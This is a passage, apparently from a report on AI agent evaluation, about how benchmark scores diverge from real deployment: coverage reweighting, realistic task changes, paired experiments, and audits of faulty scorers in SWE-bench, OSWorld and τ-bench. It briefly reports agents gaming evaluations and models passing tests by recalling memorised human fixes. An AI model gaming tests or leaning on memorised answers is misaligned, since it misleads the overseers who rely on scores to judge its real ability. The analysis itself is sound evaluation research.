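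If agents do better on checkable work than on other work, this preference inflates scores. Suppose a program can grade a share g of the work in deployment, and the agent succeeds at rate s₁ on that part and s₀ on the rest. A suite made only of gradable tasks then overstates success in deployment by

$$s_1-\left[g\,s_1+(1-g)\,s_0\right]=(1-g)(s_1-s_0)$$

With g = 0.4, s₁ = 0.6 and s₀ = 0.3, the overstatement is 18 points. An evaluator who relies only on automatic scorers cannot estimate s₀, because it covers the work those scorers cannot grade. Estimating s₀ requires human graders for at least a sample of that work.

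There is good reason to expect s₁ to be larger. AI developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. The model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon work's main authors points out that any task a program can grade can serve as such a training environment. Agents therefore get much of their training on the same sort of task that makes up the suites. According to the note, evaluators who wanted gradable tasks that do not overestimate real performance at all would essentially have to make more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

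Developers also select tasks by difficulty. A suite on which every agent scores 95% cannot distinguish between them, so Keren and colleagues list difficulty among the qualities a good benchmark needs. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. This excludes routine work that agents already handle, which lowers the score relative to real use. It also excludes work far beyond their abilities, which raises the score. The net effect depends on how much of each kind of work the deployment contains. METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that selection bias remains possible.

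The available material further limits which tasks a suite can include. SWE-bench could draw on so many pull requests because open-source projects publish their code, discussions and tests. Companies rarely publish their personnel decisions or contract negotiations, so nobody can collect management or legal tasks in the same way. SWE-bench also requires at least one test to go from failing to passing. This excludes whole kinds of programming, such as tidying up code without changing what it does, which should not alter the result of any test of the code's behaviour.

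The kinds of work a task suite covers matter because agents do better at some kinds than others. When METR applied its method beyond software in a 2025 follow-up, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. On tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have one of one to three minutes on visual computer use. Models have improved since, so the ratio may have changed.

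Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave a more extreme example in 2025. If researchers had measured horizons in chess, computers of the early 1990s would have appeared capable of tasks lasting hours or days. The conversion from playing strength to task length is speculative, but nobody would have inferred that those computers could do an afternoon's office work. Task length can also fail to predict a model's success within programming. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a suite of paid freelance jobs, although price should roughly track the hours of work involved. The METR note does not explain this result.

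### Comparing the shares and reweighting

An evaluator can test a suite's coverage by labelling a sample of real requests and the suite's tasks by type, then comparing each type's share of the two sets. The types should separate tasks that agents complete at different rates. Sorting coding tasks by programming language, for example, will not help if success depends mainly on how clearly the request is written. It also helps to have two people label some of the tasks independently, because a type they often disagree on cannot be weighted precisely.

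If every type in the requests also appears in the suite, the evaluator can correct the shares by reweighting. Each task of type k gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{\text{share of type }k\text{ in deployment}}{\text{share of type }k\text{ in the suite}}$$

and the corrected score is the weighted average of the results. Suppose the suite in the worked example has 100 tasks, 80 well-specified and 20 ill-specified, while the company's requests are split 30/70. Each well-specified task gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and each ill-specified task a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. With a perfect scorer, the agent passes 48 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, for a raw score of 50%. The weighted score is (48 × 0.375 + 2 × 3.5)/100 = 25%, the agent's true success rate in deployment.

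The correction makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now rests on 20 tasks. One more pass among the ill-specified tasks would raise the weighted score by 3.5 points, and one more among the well-specified tasks by less than 0.4. Survey statisticians summarise the loss with an effective sample size, for which Leslie Kish proposed the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{80\times0.375^2+20\times3.5^2}\approx 39$$

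After reweighting, the 100 tasks give about as much precision as 39 tasks drawn in the company's own proportions. Around a score of 25%, the 95% interval is about 14 points either way with 39 tasks, compared with 8.5 points with 100. The figure of 39 comes from Kish's formula, which assumes that results vary equally within each type. Here the agent fails nearly all the ill-specified tasks, so their results vary less and the interval is closer to 10 points either way. Reweighting is still more precise than discarding well-specified tasks until the proportions match, which would leave only 29 tasks. Writing more ill-specified tasks would be better than either.

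Labelling mistakes matter most for the type with the large weight. If two of the 20 tasks labelled ill-specified were actually well-specified, the agent would be expected to pass three of the 20 instead of two, and the estimate would rise from 25% to 28.5%. Reweighting, like rebuilding the suite, doesn't correct the scorer's errors or any difference in difficulty between suite tasks and real tasks of the same type. Real tasks are often messier and depend on context that the suite leaves out.

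Reweighting cannot make up for a type of work with no tasks in the suite, because there is no result to weight. The evaluator can only say how much the gap might matter. Suppose 20% of a company's requests are legal work, which the suite lacks, and the agent succeeds on 60% of everything else after reweighting. Its overall success rate would be 48% if it failed at all the legal work and 68% if it succeeded at all of it. Even a small set of legal tasks would begin to narrow that range, but more tasks of the other types would not. For safety conclusions, the missing type may be a rare but dangerous situation, and its small share of use is a poor measure of how much it matters.

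## How suite tasks differ from real tasks of the same kind

Reweighting cannot fix unrealistic tasks. Realism is how closely a suite task resembles a real task of the same kind in its context, wording, environment and feedback. A suite that includes every kind of work in the right proportion has perfect coverage, but its realism is poor if each task has been tidied into a form no employee would receive.

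Real conditions can make a task easier as well as harder. A developer who types a vague request can answer questions about it later, and a reviewer can send a flawed patch back for another try. An evaluator therefore has to measure whether each difference raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

### Formal issues and typed requests

People write GitHub issues so that strangers can act on them, and often include examples that reproduce the error, as in the Sphinx report. A developer working with an agent is more likely to type something like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", an example from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026). *RealSWE* used opening requests from SWE-chat, a public dataset of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that asked for a bug fix or a feature. A language model sorted the contents of each request by type.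 In 88% of the requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are that sparse.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the missing information by reducing 381 of the two suites' issues to the same sparse contents and rewording them casually. They left the code, the human fix and the tests unchanged. Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times. Their success rates were 4.0 to 8.0 points lower on the reworded versions, with an average drop of 6.4 points, and one model rose from fourth place to second.

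The team then removed one type of information at a time and tested four of the models. Casual wording alone made no measurable difference. For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous details, the description of the user's system and the steps to reproduce the error lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the correct behavior lowered them by another 8.0 points. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points.

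Part of the 8-point loss may come from the scorer. If a server crashes on empty input, a reasonable fix could return either an empty result or an error message. The hidden tests may accept only the one the maintainers chose, so an agent that chooses the other fails. In a real session the developer would say which one they wanted, but the agents in this experiment received a single message and could not ask.

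The 6.4-point drop probably overstates the effect on the two suites as a whole. The team used only issues that contained every type of information, about a third of the total, and cutting these down removes the most information. The cut-down versions also resemble only the 88% of real requests that give little detail. The seven models tested did not include the strongest available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a developer wants.

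*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), an earlier experiment, found larger effects when it rewrote formal issues as chat-style queries, using records of how developers talk to a popular coding assistant. It found that the original issues overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% in relative terms on public suites, compared with about 10–16% on a private suite. The overstatement may be larger on public suites because models had seen those issues in training, so rewording them removed a familiar cue as well as some information. Kim and colleagues point out that the rewrites changed several properties of each request at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the drop in scores.

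### Context and baseline times

Even a detailed request leaves out much of what an experienced employee knows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, calls this knowledge "context". For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may guess its cause from earlier bugs in the same package, and may know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its tasks to need little context.

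METR also ran a small test on work that was not designed in this way. It took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories, split one in two, and gave the resulting tasks to agents and outside contractors. Only four of the tasks have times for both a maintainer and a contractor. The maintainers took 5, 5, 5 and 20 minutes. The contractors took 69, 81, 93 and 113 minutes, roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and the 113-minute solution still needed changes.

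The agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. One issue was to add simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer took about five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, but no agent completed it in about 30 runs.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that a time horizon may correspond better to the work of a person with little context than to that of an experienced colleague. If contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, an agent with a two-hour horizon could be expected to succeed half the time on repository work that takes a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Four tasks from one repository are too few to establish such a conversion, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The match between agents and contractors may also be partly a coincidence,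 because the contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble working within a larger codebase.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale draws a stronger conclusion from the same test. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR measures the wrong thing, because most software development depends on context. The blogger says that to predict when agents will automate programming jobs, METR should compare them with people who know the project, on tasks that require knowing it. This is a good objection to using the horizon to forecast job automation, but it matters less for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, who would also start without context.

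Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are also inflated because METR paid its contractors by the hour, which rewarded slow work. METR did offer bonuses for speed, however. It also counts only successful attempts, and Kwa and colleagues expect this to make the recorded times for long tasks too short, because people who would have needed longer often gave up.

If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would shrink by that factor, but their doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the inflation is probably uneven. Experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case progress has been slower than METR's graph suggests. In its January 2026 note, METR answers that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much.

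Suppose, as an extreme case, that the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks and 18 times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range of lengths is then a factor of about 560 instead of 10,000, which is 9 doublings instead of 13. A doubling time of seven months would become about ten, which is noticeably slower but still fast exponential growth. The note concedes that most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

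### Nine chosen files or a whole company

A suite usually gives the agent the documents it needs, but an employee has to find them among everything else the company has stored. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured the difference by rebuilding a pharmaceutical company from anonymized records donated by a real company. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. For each task, each expert also picked the materials an agent would need, as benchmark designers normally do. They chose a median of nine files per task.

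Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every task four times with the files the experts had selected and four times with every file that an employee in that role could see, which meant 775 files for half of the tasks. The instructions, the contents of the documents and the 72 grading criteria were the same in both conditions. The agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the experts' selections and 68.0% with all the files. The 95% interval for this 8.7-point difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6, because there were only eight tasks.

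The loss came almost entirely from searching. Agents read the evidence needed for a criterion 90.4% of the time with the selected files and 72.8% of the time with the full set. When they did read it, they met the criterion at nearly the same rate, 82.7% with the selected files and 84.2% with the full set. Hua and Lian then estimated how the agents would have done with the full set if they had found the evidence as often as they did in the small one. With the full set, agents met 84.2% of the criteria whose evidence they had read and about 23% of the others, so the estimate is

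$$0.904\times84.2\%+0.096\times23\%\approx78.4\%$$

which is slightly more than they achieved with the selected files. The calculation assumes that criteria with hard-to-find evidence are otherwise no harder than the rest, which the experiment did not test.

Giving agents the right files also shrank Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points when both had to search to 7.7 points. The overall order of the three agents was the same in both conditions, but the leading agent changed in three of the eight tasks. Some of these changes may be chance, because each comparison rests on only 20 to 56 graded results per agent and condition.

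An expert's selection can also make a task harder. On a task about defending a validation study, agents met 78.7% of the criteria with the full set and 65.7% with the selected files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that help agents understand the evidence. For another task, one expert's first selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, and a check before the experiment caught the omission. Even after such repairs, switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the success rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. Benchmark developers rarely report who chose the files or how, so users of a suite cannot tell how much of a score depends on that choice.

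### Revision, irreversible steps and other people

SWE-bench records a single verdict on a single submission. In an ordinary project, a reviewer can ask for changes and the contributor can make them. METR's maintainers graded solutions to their own issues on a scale that reflects this, giving 0 to a solution that needed fundamental rework, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 to one with small blemishes that they could merge anyway, and 1 to one that was ready. An agent whose patches usually earn 0.25 could be useful to a team that reviews its work, but would score close to zero on a suite that gives it one attempt. However, the maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes grading each solution, which would use up most of the time saved on an issue they could have fixed themselves in five.

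Mistakes also have milder consequences in a test. Each SWE-bench run starts from a fresh copy of the repository, so an agent that deletes the wrong file can often restore it and still pass. At work, the same agent might send an email to the wrong customer or delete data that nobody has backed up. Kwa and colleagues list this as one difference between METR's tasks and real ones, since very few of METR's tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake.

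Suppose a job involves 20 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each. If it can notice and repair every mistake, it always succeeds. If no mistake can be undone, it gets through all 20 steps without one only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). METR observes in its note that people will automate certain tasks only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and estimates that measuring horizons at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task length.

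Agents in most coding suites also work alone. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers changed the code in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. The team tested how agents cope with such changes on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user changed a few lines and sent a message about the change. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task. The team had checked that even the correct human fix would fail the tests with the edit in place. Across nine models, success fell by 7.7 points on average. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5, while MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth.

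Tan and colleagues also tried small edits that were consistent with the task but did not solve it. In the seven models tested with these edits, success changed by only 0.1 points on average, compared with a drop of 7.2 points from the conflicting edits. The conflict therefore caused the drop, rather than the mere presence of someone else's edits.

The 7.7-point drop comes from a deliberately difficult situation, and the drop for shared work in general is probably smaller. If users made conflicting edits in 10% of sessions, for example, the average drop over all sessions would be about 0.8 points. It is also unclear what the agent should have done. In 63% of the failures that the team examined, the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place, but a developer who deliberately changed a line and announced it might be annoyed if the agent changed it back. Asking the user would often be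 best, but the tests give no credit for that.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tried to study many such differences together by listing 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder for agents than METR's tasks. The factors include whether a task is novel, uses up a limited resource, involves real-time coordination or comes from a real-world setting. Each task scored one point per factor. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

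Longer tasks are harder, so the team compared each task's success rate with the rate that its length would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Agents succeeded less often on the messier half of the tasks than on the less messy half, but improved at a similar rate on both. On tasks that take people under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between the earliest 2023 models and the newest models in the study.

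Witkin argues that the result for the messier half should have been METR's headline. METR describes messiness as a difference between its tasks and real work, so the messier half is more realistic, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of it. METR had not commented on his arguments when the article appeared.

His figure mixes the effect of messiness with the effect of task length. Since success on the messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points, the best models must have passed at least 40% of those, and longer tasks must have lowered the overall rate to below 30%. A 30% success rate also can't be compared directly with a time horizon. A separate time horizon for the messier half would have been a fairer headline.

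Even that horizon would not have described typical real work, because the tasks in the messier half are still fairly tidy. The measured relationship also cannot be extended to much messier tasks. If each messiness factor lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, a task with a messiness score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average METR task of the same length. For many tasks that would be below zero, so the relationship must stop being linear somewhere beyond the range that METR tested.

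METR's defence relies on the trend in horizons. If messiness divides every horizon by a constant factor, agents reach any given horizon later, but horizons still double just as often. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all horizons would delay agents with a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, whereas the delay would be 4.8 years if horizons took twice as long to double. They found no sign of slower progress on messier tasks, but acknowledged that the differences between their tasks and real ones cast doubt on whether the rapid improvement would carry over to real tasks.

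The January 2026 note maintains this position. Its author lists messiness, context and clear definition among the ways METR's tasks differ from the real world. He says that many people overstate the precision of the horizons, and that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any particular model's figure. On that view, Witkin is right that the published horizons should not be read as how long a piece of ordinary work agents can complete, but this does not refute the trend. The evidence that the trend also holds for messy work is still limited. It comes from models released before mid-2025 and from tasks with at most half of the 16 factors.

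The messiness scores also cannot show which factor makes agents do worse. Each factor adds one point, so a novel problem counts as much as a limited budget. Messier tasks may also differ from tidier ones in unlisted ways, such as requiring rarer knowledge. To find out what a single factor does, an evaluator has to change it while keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Changing one feature at a time

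The experiments with shortened requests, company files and conflicting edits share a design that evaluators can use for other features. The evaluator picks one feature, prepares two versions of each task that differ only in that feature, and runs the same agent on both. For task i, let aᵢ be the agent's success rate on the original version and bᵢ its success rate on the changed one. The estimated effect is the average of the differences dᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ over n tasks, with a standard error that depends on how much those differences vary:

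$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard in either version, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

For example, suppose an agent attempts the original and changed versions of 200 tasks once each, and passes 60% of the originals and 52% of the changed ones. It passes only the original on 15% of tasks and only the changed version on 7%. The paired estimate is a loss of 8 points with a margin of error of 6.4 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. If the evaluator had used a different set of 200 tasks for each version, the margin of error for the same loss would be 9.7 points, and the evaluator could not rule out that the change had no effect.

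Agents can also give different results on identical tasks, so each version of a task needs several runs. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, conflicting edits turned solved tasks into unsolved ones about three times as often as the reverse. An evaluator who counted only the newly failed tasks would have overstated the edits' effect.

Several precautions make the result easier to interpret. The evaluator should check that the changed task still has the same goal and that the correct answer can still be worked out, because otherwise a lower score may only mean that the task has become impossible. It also helps to include a harmless version of the change, as Tan and colleagues did with their compatible edits and Kim and colleagues did with casual wording that kept all the information. If grading involves judgement, the grader should not know which version produced the result. Hua and Lian did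 this and also mixed the two kinds of run over the same period, so that a change in a provider's service would affect both.

A paired experiment estimates the effect of one feature for particular agents and tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost 1.8 points to conflicting edits on SWE-bench Verified and 10 points on a suite of longer tasks, although the second figure comes from only 25 tasks. The effect on a company's overall success rate also depends on how often the feature occurs in its work, which only data from real use can show. The effects can change with the next model, too.

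Separate experiments on several features cannot simply be added together. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with clear requests and tidy files, 50% when only the request is vague, and 50% when only the files are cluttered. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed on 40% of tasks with both problems. But a vague request gives the agent little idea of what to search for, so its actual success rate might be 20%. The interaction is the difference between the observed and the expected result:

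$$20-(50+50-60)=-20\text{ points}$$

Two experiments that each change one feature would miss this, because neither includes a task with both problems.

In Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen 3.7 Max, sending the user's message without changing the code raised success by 3.0 points, and changing the code without sending the message lowered it by 2.5. These effects add up to a gain of 0.5 points, but making both changes lowered success by 3.0. For GLM 5.1, the sum of the separate effects matched the combined effect exactly. Differences of a few points on 200 tasks can be due to chance, so it would take a larger experiment to establish whether the interaction in Qwen's results is real.

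To detect interactions between features, an evaluator has to run combinations of them as well. Two features require four versions of each task, three require eight, and all 16 of METR's messiness factors would require 65,536. An evaluator can therefore test only a few combinations and should start with those most common in the deployment.

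## Scorers that reject correct work

A scorer that rejects correct work produces a false fail, even if the task is realistic. A broken task, by contrast, is one that no agent can complete, perhaps because a website has gone offline or the instructions point to a missing file. The run did fail, but the failure isn't evidence about the agent's skill.

An evaluator can correct a false fail by regrading the same run with a better scorer. Regrading doesn't help with a broken task because no run contains a correct result, so the evaluator has to either drop the task or repair it and rerun the agents. In the notation of the worked example, false fails raise the false-fail rate b, while broken tasks lower the true success rate p.

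Many faulty tasks fall between the two. The agent can follow the instructions, but the tests also require something that the instructions leave out. Correct work then usually fails, although an agent can pass by guessing the missing requirement. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as faulty if passing it requires information that is not in the prompt, the supplied files or standard knowledge of the field, even if the agent also made mistakes. The number of faulty tasks can therefore differ from the number of false fails, since an agent may have written bad code for a faulty task.

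### Unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's original screening of SWE-bench Verified left some unfair tests in place. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

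In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require an implementation detail that the issue doesn't mention. One example comes from pylint, a Python code checker that includes pyreverse, a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function named get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python can't load the test file, and its tests fail without running.

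Another 18.8% of the audited tasks have tests for behaviour that the task description doesn't request. In the mathematics library sympy, the function nthroot_mod finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it left out x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The human pull request fixed this problem and two others, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

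OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 found hard, so the figure of 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Unfair tests can make a task hard, so they are probably rarer among the other 362. Some may still have them, since o3's success shows only that the tests accept at least one correct solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) for overly strict tests.

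If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress may therefore have appeared to slow partly because there were few tasks left that agents could still pass.

### How strict tests reward memory

An agent that has memorized the original pylint fix can supply the name get_annotation without finding it in the issue. Many models have probably seen the fixes in training, because SWE-bench's projects are public and AI developers train models on public code. This exposure to test material is called contamination.

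In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task suite.

Some of the 31 passes may come from good guesses about how a project names things. To test for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced details of the human fix or the task description for some tasks. Gemini produced the corrected search pattern and the line numbers of the change when given only the identifier of the Django username task. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many of GPT-5.2's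 31 passes depended on memory.

Strict tests can distort comparisons between equally skilled agents. Suppose two agents each write a working fix for half of the 82 faulty tasks, but only one remembers the unstated names. That agent passes 41 more tasks and scores 8.2 points higher. The scorer's false-fail rate differs between the two agents, so its ranking is unreliable.

Fairer tests would remove this advantage, but an agent could still copy a remembered fix instead of working one out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired version of another coding suite, lists memorised fixes as a remaining limitation.

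### The replacement suite

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the suite's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI had these 286 tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each repository, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the suite. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the suite.

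"Broken" here includes tasks that agents can complete, even those whose tests are weak enough to let incomplete work pass. The agent-assisted review judged weak tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the suite, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Without these tasks, the broken share is about 23% and 25% respectively, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks may reject correct work. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find faults.

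Agents can still pass tasks with these faults. The best score on the suite had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the agent-assisted review's count, only about 561 tasks are free of faults that could cause correct work to be rejected. The best agent must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with such faults, whether by guessing, remembering the fix or happening to make the same choices as the maintainers.

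*SWE-Bench Pro V2* later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and reports that leading systems now solve almost every task. This suggests that faulty tasks had caused many of the remaining failures, although retiring difficult tasks would also have raised scores.

### Web, desktop and customer-service agents

Programs that grade web and desktop agents also reject correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models each judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The team concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, counting both successful runs marked as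 failures and broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

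WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. On one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed which five of the top ten posts about books recommended a single book, but the scorer rejected its answer. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. Regrading could correct the wrongly rejected WebArena answers, but AssistantBench's broken tasks need a working environment. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

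The differences between benchmarks are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% interval for five wrong verdicts out of 23 is about 10% to 42%. Even WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

Deciding whether a verdict is wrong is also hard. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, each model or group called between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Without the screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 false fails instead of 14 and 10, so an evaluator who keeps only text logs may miss many false fails.

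People can agree much more closely when the output is easier to inspect. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of data-engineering tasks, reviewers attributed each faulty column to either the agent or the benchmark. On a sample of 50 columns, their agreement was 0.851, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the exact type of fault (0.755).

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger share of faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline suite, 25 of 50. They first searched the records of 13 models for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. They then had language models assess the failed runs and checked the tasks by hand. In nine of the faulty tasks, the expected actions conflict with the airline's written policy, so an agent can fail for following it. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in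 the database or the grading.

Excluding these 25 tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 score from 20.8% to 40.0%. This score estimates the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. Each half of the suite has 25 tasks, so the average for the faulty half must have been 1.6%.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original suite hid about half of the agents' capability. Excluding the tasks doesn't establish this on its own, because dropping tasks that agents rarely pass raises the average even if those tasks are merely hard, and they did not run the agents on repaired versions. There is independent evidence that most of the excluded tasks are faulty, since a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among the 25.

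Small errors in a grading program can have large effects too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks. The bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In January 2026, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its time-horizon suite and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily game the tasks.

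Kirgis and colleagues also report a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The scorer accepted only a narrow range of numerical answers. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval from the results. This interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the average, so if all three results are identical, it has zero width and excludes an answer that differs only in its last decimal place. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that the team declared the benchmark solved after Opus 4.5 ran with a better scaffold and people corrected a few grades.

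### Why METR found only one case

METR found far fewer false fails in a March 2026 study of whether maintainers would merge agents' patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). METR used this result to support its assumption that a patch that fails the tests would also fail a maintainer's review.

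The audits sampled different things and counted different faults:

| Audit | Sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Faulty tasks | 59.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | Faulty tasks, as a share of all 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 failed runs | Wrong verdicts | 15.3% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 50 airline tasks | Faulty tasks | 50% |
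| METR | 31 failed patches on 27 issues | Issues with a valid rejected patch | 3.7% |

OpenAI's first audit concentrated on tasks where false fails were likely. METR did not choose its patches at random. They came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects, which did not include pylint or sympy. Even if the sample were random, the 95% interval for 27 issues would run from about 1% to 18%.

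METR's standard was also stricter, because it counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject working code. A working patch in poor style that failed the tests would therefore be a false fail by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had already merged.

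The strength of the agents matters as well. If a is the false-pass rate, the share of an agent's failures that are false fails is

$$\frac{b\,p}{b\,p+(1-a)(1-p)}$$

If a scorer rejects 5% of correct work and never accepts bad work, about 2% of the recorded failures are false for an agent that does correct work on 30% of tasks. For an agent that does correct work on 90%, 31% are false, because it produces much more correct work for the scorer to reject and has far fewer real failures. METR's study used agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its low figure may not hold for stronger agents.

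For the same reason, the share of failures that are false differs from b. Dong and colleagues classed 10.7% of failed runs as false fails. If that share held and all passes were correct, b would be about 7% for an agent that scored 60% and about 49% for an agent that scored 10%. To conclude that an agent lacks an ability, an evaluator needs b for that agent, which none of these audits provides.

### Checking a scorer for false fails

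The easiest check is to run the reference solution through the whole evaluation. If it fails, either the environment or the scorer is faulty. This check would expose a task that requires missing battery data, but it cannot detect the fault in the pylint task, because the reference solution contains get_annotation and therefore passes. Every human fix in SWE-bench Verified passes its tests, including the fixes for the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty.

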